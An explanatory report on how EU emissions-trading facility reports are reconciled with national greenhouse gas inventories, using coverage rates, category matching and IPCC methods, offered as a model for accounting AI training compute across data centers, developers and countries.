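# Reconciling facility reports with national totals: greenhouse gas inventories as a model for counting AI compute

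## Facility reports, national inventories and the compute figures that resemble them

The carbon dioxide from a large power plant in the European Union appears in two official accounts. The first is the plant's yearly report under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a market in which power stations and factories need an allowance for every tonne they emit. The second is the national inventory, a country's yearly estimate of all its greenhouse gas emissions by sector. The inventory does not list the plant separately but includes the emissions from its fuel in the figure for public electricity and heat. Different people compile the two accounts for different reasons, and the totals need not match.

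People who want to govern artificial intelligence face a newer version of the same problem. Training and running AI models takes very large amounts of computing, or compute, and a data center, an AI developer and a national government could each report a figure for it. A government that wanted to limit the compute behind a single model would need to check those figures against one another. No country yet keeps an account that combines all three. Emissions accounting already does something similar for smokestacks, so it is a useful example to study.

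### One plant, two figures

A hypothetical gas-fired plant burns 10,000 terajoules of natural gas in a year. Its operator meters the gas and has samples tested in a laboratory, which show that it releases 55.6 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, so the operator reports 556,000 tonnes. Once a verifier (an outside auditor approved by a national accreditation body) has checked the report, the 556,000 tonnes become the plant's verified emissions.

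In this example the inventory team uses national energy statistics rather than that report. The statistics show the country's power stations burning 100,000 terajoules of gas, which the team multiplies by a standard figure of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule to get 5.61 million tonnes. The plant's implied share is 561,000 tonnes, though no one records it separately. The two accounts differ by 5,000 tonnes for this plant, a little under 1 per cent, even though neither contains a mistake.

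The plant reports its emissions to settle what it owes. Under the ETS it is an installation, meaning a plant or site that must report its own emissions. The European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025) explains that each allowance covers one tonne of CO2 equivalent (a unit that expresses other gases by their warming effect) and that the number of allowances shrinks every year, so that companies cut emissions where it costs least. Auctions of allowances raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to the Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026).

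With that much money at stake, an operator gains by under-reporting, so regulators check in layers. For 2024, the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 94 verifiers for installations, accredited by 23 countries. National authorities then review the verified reports. Finland and the Netherlands analysed every report in detail, while Belgium analysed one in ten and Sweden one in twenty. Only three countries reported rejecting any reports for non-compliance, 14 in total. So few rejections could mean that operators report carefully or that authorities review lightly, and the counts alone don't show which.

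Countries, by contrast, compile inventories because a treaty requires them to. Parties to the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement use inventories to show progress against their commitments, so an inventory has to include cattle, landfills, home boilers and the carbon that forests take up, which ETS reports don't cover. *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990–2023 and inventory document 2025* (Mandl, Pinterits and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's schedule. Member states send their inventories to the Commission by 15 January. The European Environment Agency returns its first findings by 28 February, the states respond by 15 March, and the finished EU inventory goes to the UN by 15 April.

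The national inventory is slow to appear, and the one submitted in April 2025 ended with 2023. On the same timetable, emissions from 2025 would reach the UN in April 2027, whereas 117 Irish industrial and power sites had reported their 2025 emissions by 31 March 2026, according to *Ireland’s greenhouse gas emissions from power generation and industry down*, a notice from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency.

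Governments also have a domestic reason to know which account each tonne belongs in. Transport, buildings, agriculture and waste fall under separate national targets in the Effort Sharing Regulation, and the Commission intends to ask nine countries that are off course for corrective plans, as EUbusiness' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell 1.6 pct in 2025* (2026) reports. Counting a tonne in the wrong account would make progress look better than it is on one target and worse on the other.

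None of this means the totals have to match. Facility reporting programmes usually serve a purpose other than building inventories, as noted in *Approaches to Data Collection* (Eggleston, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the guidelines countries follow when they compile inventories. Thresholds, exemptions for trivial sources and differing definitions of a sector leave the facility data incomplete. Inventory compilers may also take figures straight from the facility reports, in which case agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

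### Activity data, emission factors and tiers

Both figures for the invented plant come from one multiplication. Activity data are the measured quantity that causes the emissions; the IPCC's *Glossary* (2019) gives energy use, metal production and land areas among its examples. (The IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN body that writes the inventory guidelines.) An emission factor is the emissions per unit of that activity. The GHG Institute's *Other terms*, a glossary from a training course, adds that factors often come from averaging a sample of measurements, so they describe typical operation and may miss a particular site. For the plant, with the standard factor:

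10,000 TJ of gas × 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per TJ = 561,000 tonnes of CO2

The CO2 from burning a fuel depends on the fuel's carbon content and hardly at all on the boiler, so a country can use one emission factor for all its natural gas. Methane and nitrous oxide emissions depend heavily on the equipment, so a single national factor for them is a much rougher estimate.

The IPCC sorts methods into three tiers by how much local knowledge they use. At Tier 1, a country multiplies its national statistics by a default factor from the guidelines. At Tier 2, it replaces the default with a factor for its own fuels or processes. Tier 3 uses detailed models or data from individual facilities, such as the plant's laboratory result. A Tier 1 estimate is always possible, as Eggleston and colleagues note, so a country can always produce a complete inventory, even if some of its estimates are crude. They recommend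 Tier 2 or 3 for "key categories", broadly those that contribute most to the total.

They do not treat the higher tier as automatically better. If a plant used the IPCC default emission factor, its report doesn't improve on the factor the inventory team already had. Where better fuel statistics would give the same accuracy for less work, a facility-by-facility method may not be worth building.

The plant's report is a bottom-up figure, and adding up such reports gives a bottom-up total. A top-down figure starts with a quantity for the whole country, such as the gas that all power stations burned, and may never be broken down by plant. The labels are relative. The EU's inventory total is a direct sum of the national totals, so it is bottom-up with respect to countries even where a country's own estimate is top-down with respect to plants. Errors can also occur in the addition itself. Mandl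 and colleagues disclose that an aggregation error in the Cypriot waste figures left the sum of the member states about 0.4 million tonnes away from the EU total.

Two further terms compare a bottom-up total with a national one. Suppose the reporting gas plants in the invented country declare a total of 5.2 million tonnes, and the inventory gives 5.61 million. The coverage rate, which is the facility-reported total for a category divided by the inventory's total for it, is 93 per cent. The residual, which is the inventory's total minus the facility-reported total, is 0.41 million tonnes. It may come from plants too small to report, or it may be partly due to differences between the two methods.

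Regulators can also count further up the supply chain. A second European trading system, ETS2, covers fuel burned in buildings, road transport and small industry. Nobody could audit every boiler and car, so fuel suppliers must report instead. The compute equivalent would be to count chips when a supplier delivers them, before anyone uses them.

### The size of the EU system

The ETS covered 8,704 installations in power, heat and industry in 2024, according to the European Commission. Together they emitted 1,033 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Of the installations, 6,186 were small (under 50,000 tonnes a year), 1,951 were medium (50,000 to 500,000 tonnes) and 567 were large (above 500,000 tonnes). The invented plant would count as large.

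These bands show that a minority of the sites produces most of the emissions. The 6,186 small sites made up 71 per cent of all sites, and 4,872 of them were in a sub-class below 25,000 tonnes. Even if every small site had emitted up to the ceiling of its class, together they would have accounted for about 188 million tonnes, or 18 per cent of total emissions, and their actual share is surely lower. Fifteen countries exempt some of their smallest sites from the system, on condition that other measures apply. These exempt sites number a little over 600 and together emit 3.5 million tonnes, equal to 0.3 per cent of what the remaining installations emit.

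The whole system, which also covers 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, accounts for approximately 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, according to the European Commission. Dividing the installations' 1,033 million tonnes by the EU's inventory total of 2,908 million gives 36 per cent. The figures are sound, but they have to be put on the same basis before their ratio means much. The installations' figure is for 2024 and leaves out planes and ships, while the inventory total is for 2023. The inventory covers the 27 member states, while the ETS also includes Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the power stations of Northern Ireland. The inventory total is also a net figure, which subtracts the 198 million tonnes taken up by forests and other land. Adding those back lowers the share to 33 per cent.

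Facility reports also quickly show where a change came from. EUbusiness reports that ETS emissions fell by about 2 per cent in 2025 and those of industrial installations by 3.3 per cent, with iron and steel, cement and chemicals behind most of the drop. In Germany, emissions from industrial installations fell by 5.5 per cent and those from energy installations by only about 2 per cent. The national trading authority, part of the environment agency UBA, attributes the industrial decline largely to a weak economy.

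### Three levels of compute figures

The natural unit for a compute account on this pattern would be the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on a chip. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Operations are awkward to meter directly, but time is easy, so much of the bookkeeping would use chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

Getting from chip-hours to operations takes a conversion factor, just as getting from gas to CO2 does. Chips rarely work at their peak rate, because they wait for data and for one another. Utilization, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the share of a chip's peak operations that a model's calculations use. It leaves out operations that the chip repeats, for instance when software recomputes a result to avoid storing it. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for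 100 days at 40 per cent utilization. That is 24 million chip-hours, and each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations:

24,000,000 chip-hours × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Here chip-hours correspond to activity data, and operations per chip-hour to the emission factor. Operations per chip-hour is a much less settled number than the emission factor for gas. The same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 per cent utilization and 4.3 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. Utilization depends on the model, the software and the network between the chips. In that respect, operations per chip-hour resembles the emission factor for methane more than the one for CO2.

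Figures of this kind could exist at three levels. Existing rules call for some data centers and developers to report parts of them, but the scheme in the table is an analogy and does not describe an existing system.

| Level | Figure | Nearest emissions counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | The compute that the site's chips delivered in a period | An installation's verified emissions |
| Developer | A developer declaration: the operations the company states that it used, by training run or by period | None exact; an airline's report comes closest |
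| Country | A national compute total: an estimate of all AI compute delivered there in a period | The national inventory |

Agreement between the levels matters for enforcement. Suppose a rule limits every training run to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer declares that its largest run used 3 × 10²⁵. On its own, that declaration is only a statement by the party the rule restrains. It can be checked once someone can compare all the declared uses of a data center with what its hardware delivered, which is called compute accounting. If the site delivered 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year and its customers declare 1.6 × 10²⁶, the difference of 4 × 10²⁵ is a discrepancy, meaning a gap between two figures that should agree, whatever the cause. It could come from a poor estimate of utilization, a crashed run that went unrecorded, or a run that someone deliberately left out.

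The missing amount would stay under the limit even if it were added to the largest declared run, so a breach cannot be hidden at this site alone. But a developer could exceed the limit by spreading a secret run across three such sites, since three gaps of that size add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator who looked at each data center separately would find nothing alarming. To detect such a run, the regulator would need a declaration covering all the developer's sites, and a national total to check whether any data centers had not been asked to report.

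Counting AI compute closely resembles counting emissions in that the activity happens at many sites, a few of them very large, and a government wants a total for its whole territory to compare with the sites' reports. Any further similarity needs to be tested point by point, and the middle row of the table already fits poorly. An installation stays in one country and reports on itself, whereas a developer may rent chips in several data centers, at home and abroad, and one data center may serve many developers.

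Under the ETS, each airline reports to a single country, even for flights that cross many borders (eighteen operators report to Ireland, according to the EPA). The EU's inventory totals leave out international aviation, so a flight from Dublin to Paris counts towards the airline's verified emissions but towards neither country's total. Training a model partly in one country and partly in another would raise the same difficulty, and national compute totals would need a rule for dividing the training compute between the two countries.

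## How installations are matched to inventory categories, and what explains the gaps

Article 14 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1208* (2020) requires each EU member state, once a year, to divide the verified emissions of its installations among the categories of its national inventory and report how the figures compare. The country submits the form from Annex XII with its inventory, in a separate annex, and describes in words what it checked.

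The form has about fifty rows and four columns. The first three columns show a category's emissions in the inventory, the verified emissions that the country assigns to that category, and the ratio between them, which is the coverage rate. The fourth is for comments. Most rows are for CO2, with a few for nitrous oxide from chemical works and perfluorocarbons from aluminium smelters.

Each inventory category has a code. Codes beginning with 1 cover energy, which mostly means burning fuel, as in public electricity and heat (1.A.1.a). Codes beginning with 2 cover industrial processes such as cement production (2.A.1), where a chemical reaction gives off the gas, as when limestone turns into lime.

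Countries have a good deal of freedom in how they fill in the form. They need to divide verified emissions at the finest level only where possible. Otherwise they may write "included elsewhere" or "confidential", or "negligible" if the verified emissions are less than 5 per cent of the category. Iron and steel has an extra row that combines several categories, and each country decides which ones to combine. Article 14 also sets no threshold above which a country must explain a gap. Two countries could therefore follow the rules and still report ratios that mean different things.

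The table is now a routine part of inventory reporting. The Croatian environment agency, HAOP (2026), lists it among the annexes to the country's latest inventory. Umweltbundesamt's *Austria's Annual Greenhouse Gas Inventory 1990-2024* (2026) has a section on consistency with ETS data under Article 14.

An older paper, Herold's *Comparison of Verified CO2 Emissions under the EU Emission Trading Scheme* (2007), shows more of the matching because it lists the inventory categories that correspond to each ETS activity. It covers 23 countries and uses data from 2005, the first year of the ETS. Its figures for Austria are below in thousands of tonnes of CO2, with some rows merged.

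| ETS activity | Verified emissions | Corresponding inventory categories | Inventory emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion plants above 20 MW | 17,127 | Public electricity and heat | 12,736 |
| | | Fuel burned in manufacturing | 15,538 |
| | | Other energy industries, pipelines, oil and gas | 1,021 |
| Oil refineries | 2,827 | Petroleum refining | 2,827 |
| Coke ovens, ore sintering, iron and steel | 7,295 | Steel and sinter processes | 5,305 |
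| Cement and lime | 3,443 | Cement, lime and other carbonate processes | 2,682 |
| Glass | 215 | Included elsewhere | – |
| Ceramics | 447 | Brick and tile processes | 128 |
| Pulp and paper | 2,017 | Inside manufacturing, above | – |
| Total | 33,373 | | 40,236 |

The overall coverage rate is 83 per cent. Only in the refinery row can the two accounts be compared directly, and there they match to the nearest thousand tonnes. Two independent estimates would rarely match so closely, so the inventory compilers probably took the refinery figure from the ETS.

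The coverage rate in the steel row depends heavily on the choice of categories. Dividing the 7,295 by the inventory figure of 5,305 gives 138 per cent. But the inventory has another 6,393 for fuel burned in the steel industry, which is listed in the table under manufacturing. If that fuel is added to the inventory figure for steel, the same measurements give a coverage rate of 62 per cent.

### From a permit to a category

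Matching starts with a list of installations. *International Workshop Comparing ETS and NIR Monitoring Data* (Handke and Degel, 2014) describes how a German project called DENK drew up such lists for 2005 to 2009. (NIR stands for national inventory report.) The researchers used the activity named in each plant's permit, its NACE code (NACE is the EU's standard classification of industries), and the operator's description. For cement and ceramics, the permit activity and the industry code were enough. Power stations were harder because operators were using two versions of NACE at once and their descriptions left a lot of room for interpretation.

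Even finding the same plant in two databases can take some effort. *Errors and Inconsistencies in European Emission Data*, an article in the heavy-industry newsletter Industry Decarbonization, compares the ETS register with the European Industrial Emissions Portal, a public database of pollution from large sites. An Icelandic ferrosilicon plant is "Elkem Ísland" in one and "Elkem Ísland ehf." in the other. The portal treats a Hamburg steelworks as a single plant, while the ETS lists it as three installations: a direct reduction plant, an electric arc furnace and a rolling mill. Leonard Stimpfle of Ghent University and other researchers have published a dataset that links the two sources.

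A hypothetical cement works illustrates the remaining steps. It reports 800,000 tonnes of CO2, 500,000 from heating limestone and 300,000 from burning the fuel that heats it.

The next task is to match the fuels and materials each installation uses to inventory categories. A cement kiln may take coal, petroleum coke, old tyres and sewage sludge, and energy statistics often have no separate entry for the less common ones. For German cement, the DENK team matched 19 fuels and materials directly to the inventory's cement entries. Nine more had counterparts elsewhere in the inventory. At refineries, the facility reports and the inventory used different names for heavy oils, and some operators reported mixtures of refinery gas and natural gas that had no equivalent in the statistics.

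Then the 800,000 tonnes must be split, because the inventory puts the fuel emissions of a cement works under non-metallic minerals (1.A.2.f) and the limestone emissions under cement production (2.A.1), whereas the public ETS figure is a single number. Herold divided the unsplit ETS emissions from cement and lime by the inventory's process emissions alone and got an average of 160 per cent. The invented works would give the same ratio, 800,000 over 500,000, with no mistake in either account. The ratio was still useful because 18 of the 23 countries came within 10 per cent of the average, which made the others easy to spot. Lithuania, at 211 per cent, had so few plants that Herold suggested checking them one by one.

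Germany's emissions trading authority has changed how it splits a plant's emissions among inventory categories. Graichen, Jörß and colleagues (2021), in *Datenkonzepte im EU-Emissionshandel*, a handbook for the German environment agency, explain that operators list the categories that apply to their plant, but not which fuel or material belongs to which category. Until 2019 the authority assigned all of a plant's emissions to the first energy category and the first process category on the operator's list, so a plant with emissions in four categories would appear in only two. Since 2020 it has assigned each fuel and material separately, using the type that operators must state for each and, in special cases such as gas compressors, its staff's knowledge of the plant.

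The analyst then adds up the matched emissions for each category and divides the total by the inventory's figure. Graichen and colleagues list 35 inventory categories as relevant to the ETS. Of these, 28 belong to a single ETS industry and seven to several. Those seven include the catch-all "other" category for manufacturing, which appears in every industry.

### German power stations in 2009

The most detailed DENK results are for public electricity and heat. Handke and Degel give the following figures for 2009, in thousands of tonnes of CO2.

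| Fuel | ETS | Inventory | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lignite | 152,613 | 154,480 | 99% |
| Hard coal | 99,996 | 93,471 | 107% |
| Natural gas | 46,919 | 37,141 | 126% |
| Heavy heating oil | 2,008 | 1,605 | 125% |
| Blast-furnace and converter gas | 1,846 | 3,300 | 56% |
| Lignite dust and fluidised-bed coal | 1,354 | 762 | 178% |
| Light heating oil | 1,119 | 1,107 | 101% |
| Petroleum coke | 704 | 739 | 95% |

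They report a coverage rate of 102 per cent for the sector as a whole, but the ETS and inventory figures for individual fuels are much further apart. The ETS figure is 9.8 million tonnes above the inventory's for natural gas and 6.5 million tonnes above it for hard coal. For blast-furnace gas, a combustible by-product of making iron, the ETS figure is little more than half the inventory's.

For the eight fuels in the table, ETS emissions are 105 per cent of the inventory total. The overall figure of 102 per cent must therefore include other fuels, for which the inventory has several million tonnes more than the ETS. Waste is a likely one, because inventory compilers count the CO2 from burning plastics in household rubbish, but the ETS left out municipal incinerators.

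A coverage rate well above 100 per cent suggests an error, because the reporting plants cannot emit more than all plants combined. Handke and Degel suspect that the researchers had included too many installations. Many factories run their own power stations, which look much like public ones in the ETS data, while the inventory counts them under industry. If so, the gas and coal measurements are correct, but the emissions have been assigned to the wrong category.

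Handke and Degel also conclude from the 102 per cent that the ETS includes almost every public power plant and that the inventory is almost complete. The total is not enough to show either. If it wrongly included some 16 million tonnes of coal and gas emissions from factory power stations, the ETS list could have omitted public plants emitting several million tonnes without anyone noticing. A compute account that compared only national totals would have the same weakness, since chips counted twice at one data center would offset those at a data center that nobody had counted.

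The match for German cement is far more convincing. The coverage rate was 99 per cent for emissions from fuel and 101 per cent for emissions from limestone, and cement plants are large and easy to identify. Hard coal used in cement was an exception, with a low coverage rate that the project could not explain. In ceramics, the rate was about 50 per cent for fuel emissions and 140 per cent for process emissions. Many ceramics makers were too small for the ETS, which accounts for the missing fuel emissions. The process rate exceeded 100 per cent because the inventory counted process emissions only from bricks, while the ETS also included other ceramic products. In a single figure for ceramics, the shortfall and the excess would have partly cancelled out.

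### Thresholds and scope

The ETS covered ceramics works only above a certain capacity, such as 75 tonnes of product a day, and combustion plants only above 20 megawatts of heat input. Inventories have no such limits, so a coverage rate below 100 per cent is normal, and compilers have to estimate the residual by other means.

Across the 23 countries in Herold's study, the ETS covered an average of 85.4 per cent of emissions in the relevant categories. Sweden had the lowest rate at 75.2 per cent, and Greece the highest at 95.6 per cent. Part of this spread arose because countries used different legal definitions of a combustion installation in the first years of the ETS. Sweden's narrow definition left out rolling mills, among other things. Adding the 2 million tonnes of emissions that a wider definition later included raises the Swedish rate to 83 per cent. The same correction raises the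 rates for France and the United Kingdom from about 79 to about 82 per cent.

Herold attributes the high Greek coverage rate to a scarcity of small plants. She had no data on plants below the threshold, so she looked at those just above it, between 20 and 50 megawatts, which produced only 0.4 per cent of Greek ETS emissions. Her explanation is reasonable for Greece but doesn't apply generally. In Slovakia, plants of this size supposedly produced 43.5 per cent of ETS emissions, yet the coverage rate was 89.6 per cent, well above average.

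The Slovak figure itself is hard to believe. It averages about 126,000 tonnes for each of 87 plants, while a 50-megawatt boiler burning coal at full power all year would emit only about 150,000 tonnes. For the figure to be right, nearly every plant would have to be at the top of the size range, burn coal and run almost without stopping.

She also treats the similarity of the rates between countries as indirect proof that the two accounts are consistent. Similar rates do make a gross error in any one country less likely. But she concedes that differences in coverage could hide real differences in fuel data or emission factors, and a rate of 85 per cent would look the same whether small plants made up all of the other 15 per cent or large plants had failed to report some of their fuel.

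The wording of a rule can affect which plants report as much as a capacity limit does. Industry Decarbonization found that the industrial emissions portal had no CO2 figure for the Hamburg steelworks in any year except 2007, although ETS data showed its direct reduction plant emitting more than 200,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2021. Germany's environment agency replied that the portal's rules did not cover the plant. The English text of those rules refers to "pig iron", which usually means molten iron from a blast furnace, whereas direct reduction produces solid sponge iron. The German text uses a word that can also mean crude steel, and that meaning might well cover the plant.

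### Classification

Far larger gaps arise when both accounts include an emission but assign it to different categories. Herold's 2005 ratios for pulp and paper range from zero in Portugal to 1,335 per cent in Estonia and 31,803 per cent in Germany. Graichen and colleagues explain that, in a later German inventory, the paper category includes only emissions from substitute fuels, many of them biological. Emissions from coal, oil and gas burned at paper mills go into the catch-all category, and the same practice probably explains Germany's 2005 ratio.

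Germany groups nearly all factory power stations together, partly because they often move between the energy sector and industry in the statistics, for instance when a manufacturer hands its boiler house over to a separate company. If the inventory followed every move, an industry's reported emissions would rise and fall even when its actual emissions stayed the same. Confidentiality is another reason, because a category with very few plants can reveal how much fuel one company buys. Grouping the plants makes the trend easier to read, but the fuel emissions of the chemical industry, for example, can no longer be compared with the ETS.

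In Flanders, the difficulty was ownership, because many large combined heat and power plants there are joint ventures between a power company and the factory that uses the heat. One account may place such a plant in the energy sector and another in the chemical industry. At the workshop Handke and Degel report on, Kristien Aernouts of the Flemish research institute VITO said analysts had to move these plants to the same sector in both accounts before comparing the two. Data centers that one company owns and another fills with its chips would need a similar rule.

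Sweden's energy statistics were compiled by company, while ETS data could be for a company or a single plant, so the two did not always cover the same sites. If a steel company has three sites and only two are in the ETS, the emissions calculated from its fuel purchases will exceed the verified emissions of those two sites, and the company total can't be used to tell which site accounts for the difference. Sweden's inventory team had to consult the plants' environmental reports and contact operators directly. An AI developer's company-wide declaration would be just as hard to compare with figures from individual data centers.

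A steelworks may pipe its blast-furnace gas to a power station next door. Under the ETS rules, the power station reports the CO2 from burning the gas. The international guidance of the time recommended counting that CO2 under iron and steel, because the carbon went into the furnace to turn ore into iron. The carbon is counted once under either rule, but an analyst who compares only the steel rows will find a shortfall in the ETS data, which is matched by a surplus under power generation.

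### Method

Even after every plant is in the right row, the two accounts may calculate its emissions differently. A large steelworks in the ETS usually works out a mass balance. Its operator adds up the carbon that enters in coal, coke and limestone, subtracts the carbon that leaves in steel and by-products, and assumes that the rest has become CO2. Each tonne of carbon makes 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO2. An invented works that takes in 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon and sends out 50,000 would report:

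(1,000,000 − 50,000) × 44/12 ≈ 3.48 million tonnes of CO2

That may be the most reliable figure available for the site as a whole, but it doesn't show how much blast-furnace gas the works burned in its own boilers, or how much of the CO2 is a process emission. The German inventory had entries for both, and the DENK researchers found nothing in the ETS to compare with its figures for process gas. This may also explain the 56 per cent for blast-furnace gas at public power stations, though Handke and Degel do not say so.

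German data for 2017 show how much the split between fuel and process emissions matters. According to Graichen and colleagues, the inventory's figure for fuel burned in the iron and steel industry was about a fifth above the ETS figure, while the ETS figure for process emissions from metals was about 40 per cent above the inventory's. When fuel and process emissions for steel were added together, the ETS total was only 3 per cent, or 1.8 million tonnes, above the inventory's. This difference arose because the ETS total included some coke ovens that the inventory counts elsewhere. The steel row in Annex XII avoids the problem by combining fuel and process emissions.

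Differences in emission factors produce smaller gaps. For 2005, French installations reported an average of 54.7 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule of natural gas, while the French inventory used 56.7, so calculated emissions from the same gas were 3.5 per cent lower in the ETS. Herold points out that the inventory's factor also had to cover gas burned in homes and offices. In Finland the two factors were 55.05 and 55.04, and in the Czech Republic they were identical.

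The inventory and the ETS can also assign the same emission to different places. Ammonia plants produce CO2, some of which is used to make urea, a fertiliser that releases the gas once it is on a field. The inventory counts this CO2 at the farm, where it enters the air, while the ETS counts it at the ammonia plant. This raises the ETS figure for the chemical industry relative to the inventory's. In 2017, however, the ETS figure for the German chemical industry's processes was about a third below the inventory's, so other differences must have outweighed this one.

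Yara, a fertiliser company, told Industry Decarbonization that a difference in method explained why two sets of emissions figures for its nitric acid plant at Ambès in France diverged between 2019 and 2022. For the ETS, instruments measure the plant's nitrous oxide continuously and an accredited body checks the results. For the industrial emissions portal, a French reporting system multiplies an average gas flow by an average concentration. The product of these averages is too low if flow and concentration rise and fall together, and too high if one tends to rise when the other falls.

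Revisions can also cause gaps, independently of how emissions are measured. ETS figures are fixed once an operator has reported them, but inventory compilers recalculate the whole series back to 1990 when they find a better method. In Germany, the energy data for the latest year are also provisional and change the year after. A gap can therefore open or close from one inventory submission to the next without any new information about the plant.

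### Errors on both sides

Some gaps are mistakes, and verification does not catch all of them. John Watterson, who worked on the British inventory, told the DENK workshop that some refinery reports implied petroleum coke with more than 100 per cent carbon. Burning a tonne of pure carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so any report showing more CO2 per tonne of fuel has the wrong weight, emissions or fuel name. But Watterson did not want compilers to reject every unusual value. Some fuels do vary, and a figure outside the international guideline range may be correct.

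The same British comparison turned up errors in the national energy statistics, which underestimated the country's total petroleum coke use and assigned some of it to the wrong sectors. Refinery reports and other research revealed the errors, and the inventory team stopped following the official statistics for that fuel. If the team had assumed that the national figure was right, it would have adjusted the more accurate plant data to match it.

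Inventories had also missed whole sources. Herold lists several that countries added after seeing the first year of ETS data, including gas flares, limestone and soda ash used in industry, and the manufacture of glass, bricks and tiles. For one kind of iron production, Sweden's inventory had counted only the fuel and left out the limestone and most of the materials that strip oxygen from the ore. Danish compilers, who had full access to plant data, also found errors in the ETS reports.

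More recent cases come from Industry Decarbonization's comparison of the ETS with the industrial emissions portal. Both sources collect plant reports, so the comparison doesn't test national inventories, but it does show how a second source can expose reporting errors. The Elkem plant in Iceland emitted between 300,000 and 400,000 tonnes of CO2 a year according to the ETS. The portal listed 404 tonnes for 2018 and a third of a tonne for 2019. Someone had almost certainly entered the 2018 figure in tonnes and the 2019 figure in thousands of tonnes, in a field meant for kilograms.

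The ETS figures were believable in that case, and Hanno Böck, who wrote the article, suggests this is because money is at stake. That is plausible, although it also gives companies a financial reason to under-report. For ArcelorMittal's steelworks in Dunkirk, the portal's figures were higher than the ETS figures from 2013 to 2017, and neither the company nor the authorities have explained why. The cause could as easily be a difference in scope as an error.

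Errors can remain in the data even after someone finds them. The European Environment Agency passed Böck's question about Elkem to the Icelandic authorities, received no explanation and closed the enquiry. When the portal published new data in December 2025, the Icelandic figures were still wrong.

### What has improved since 2007

A few countries supplied their own figures for Herold's study, and most of the gaps in these first comparisons were small: 0.16 per cent for combustion in Denmark, up to 4 per cent for Czech cement and lime, and up to 7 per cent for French coke ovens. France put the combined effect at no more than 0.56 per cent of its total emissions. These countries had done the work and chosen to present it, so they may not have been typical.

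Access to data was a bigger obstacle at the time. Fifteen of the 23 countries used ETS reports for their inventories in the first year, but operators' fuel and production figures were confidential, so Herold could not compare the activity data behind the two accounts. She proposed that governments publish totals for each industry with more than three installations, which would keep individual companies' figures confidential. The DENK workshop was still asking for better access in 2011, because inventory compilers in some countries could not see the detailed reports.

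By the time Graichen and colleagues wrote their handbook, every member state used ETS data to check its inventory and to derive national emission factors, and almost all took some fuel data or emissions directly from the ETS. The definition of a combustion installation became more uniform in 2008. Operators now assign their own emissions to inventory categories, which gives the authorities a starting point that Herold did not have.

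The results are still uneven. In Germany's 2017 data, the inventory and ETS figures for mineral industries such as cement, lime and glass matched to within 10 per cent, and those for their process emissions matched very well. For industry as a whole, fuel emissions were almost a third higher in the inventory than in the ETS, partly because the two systems classify factory power stations differently.

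Expert reviewers now use the countries' tables every year to look for inconsistencies and to compare the ETS share of each category between countries. Graichen and colleagues consider the comparison between countries difficult and prone to error. The EU has never set a common method for assigning ETS emissions to inventory categories, so each country uses its own, and the EU-wide figures are the sum of what the countries report.

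## How facility reports are built into a national total

A country that has matched its plants to inventory categories can also use the plants' own figures in the inventory. Nearly all EU member states do this for at least some industries. Eggleston and colleagues describe the procedure in section 2.3 of their chapter in the IPCC's 2019 revision of its guidelines. Using plant data is optional, and they advise it only where it would improve the national estimate.

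### Which reports an inventory can use

The compiler first checks quality: a plant's figures should be at least as accurate as the estimate they would replace. In practice, the operator needs to calculate emissions by a method of the same or a higher tier, meter the fuel with calibrated equipment and sample it to a recognised standard. Plants in the same industry also need to use common units. A cubic metre of gas contains less energy when warm than when cold, so operators have to correct their readings to the same temperature and pressure before anyone adds them up.

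Eggleston and colleagues point out that inventory compilers may be unable to use even independently verified facility reports if the reports contain too little detail. For example, if a cement works reports only a single CO2 figure, the compiler has no fuel quantity to compare with the national statistics. Reports that can't be used as a whole may still contain usable data, such as laboratory results for the carbon content of coal.

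The compiler then checks completeness, meaning whether the reporting plants make up the whole category. They seldom do, though full coverage is more likely for a narrow category such as iron and steel than for manufacturing as a whole. A reporting plant may also be allowed to leave out its smallest sources, for instance up to 1 per cent of its CO2 from fuel, and the compiler has to add these emissions back.

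When plant reports give only partial coverage, the fuel in them has to be a subset of the fuel in the national statistics. Before subtracting the reported fuel from the national figure, the compiler needs to know that the statisticians counted the same gas, in the same industry and over the same twelve months. Eggleston and colleagues therefore want the agency that collects plant reports and the national statistics office to agree in advance on industry codes, units and deadlines.

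How the compiler uses the reports depends on the results of these checks. If coverage is complete and the plants' reported fuel use matches the national statistics, the reported emissions can replace the old estimate. If only a few plants report, their emission factors may be more useful than their emissions, because the compiler can apply those factors to the national fuel figure. Plants' fuel or production data can also improve weak national statistics, even if the compiler calculates emissions another way.

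### A formula for partial coverage

Many categories fall between these cases, with good reports from the large plants and none from the small ones. For these, Eggleston and colleagues give a formula, their Equation 2.3:

total emissions = (national activity − reporting facilities' activity) × emission factor + facility-reported emissions

In symbols, with N for national activity, P for the reporting plants' activity, k for the emission factor and R for the reported emissions:

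E = (N − P) × k + R

The compiler applies it to one fuel or process at a time and adds up the results. Take a country whose power stations burn 100 petajoules (PJ) of natural gas in a year, a petajoule being 1,000 terajoules. The plants that report burn 80 PJ of it and emit 4.48 million tonnes of CO2, which works out at 56,000 tonnes per PJ. The residual is the other 20 PJ. If the plants that burn it have the same emission factor, they emit 1.12 million tonnes:

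(100 − 80) × 56,000 + 4,480,000 = 5,600,000 tonnes

Multiplying all 100 PJ by 56,000 gives the same answer. This is always true when k is the reporting plants' own average, R/P, because (N − P) × R/P + R simplifies to N × R/P. The longer formula changes the total only if the compiler has a separate factor for the plants that don't report.

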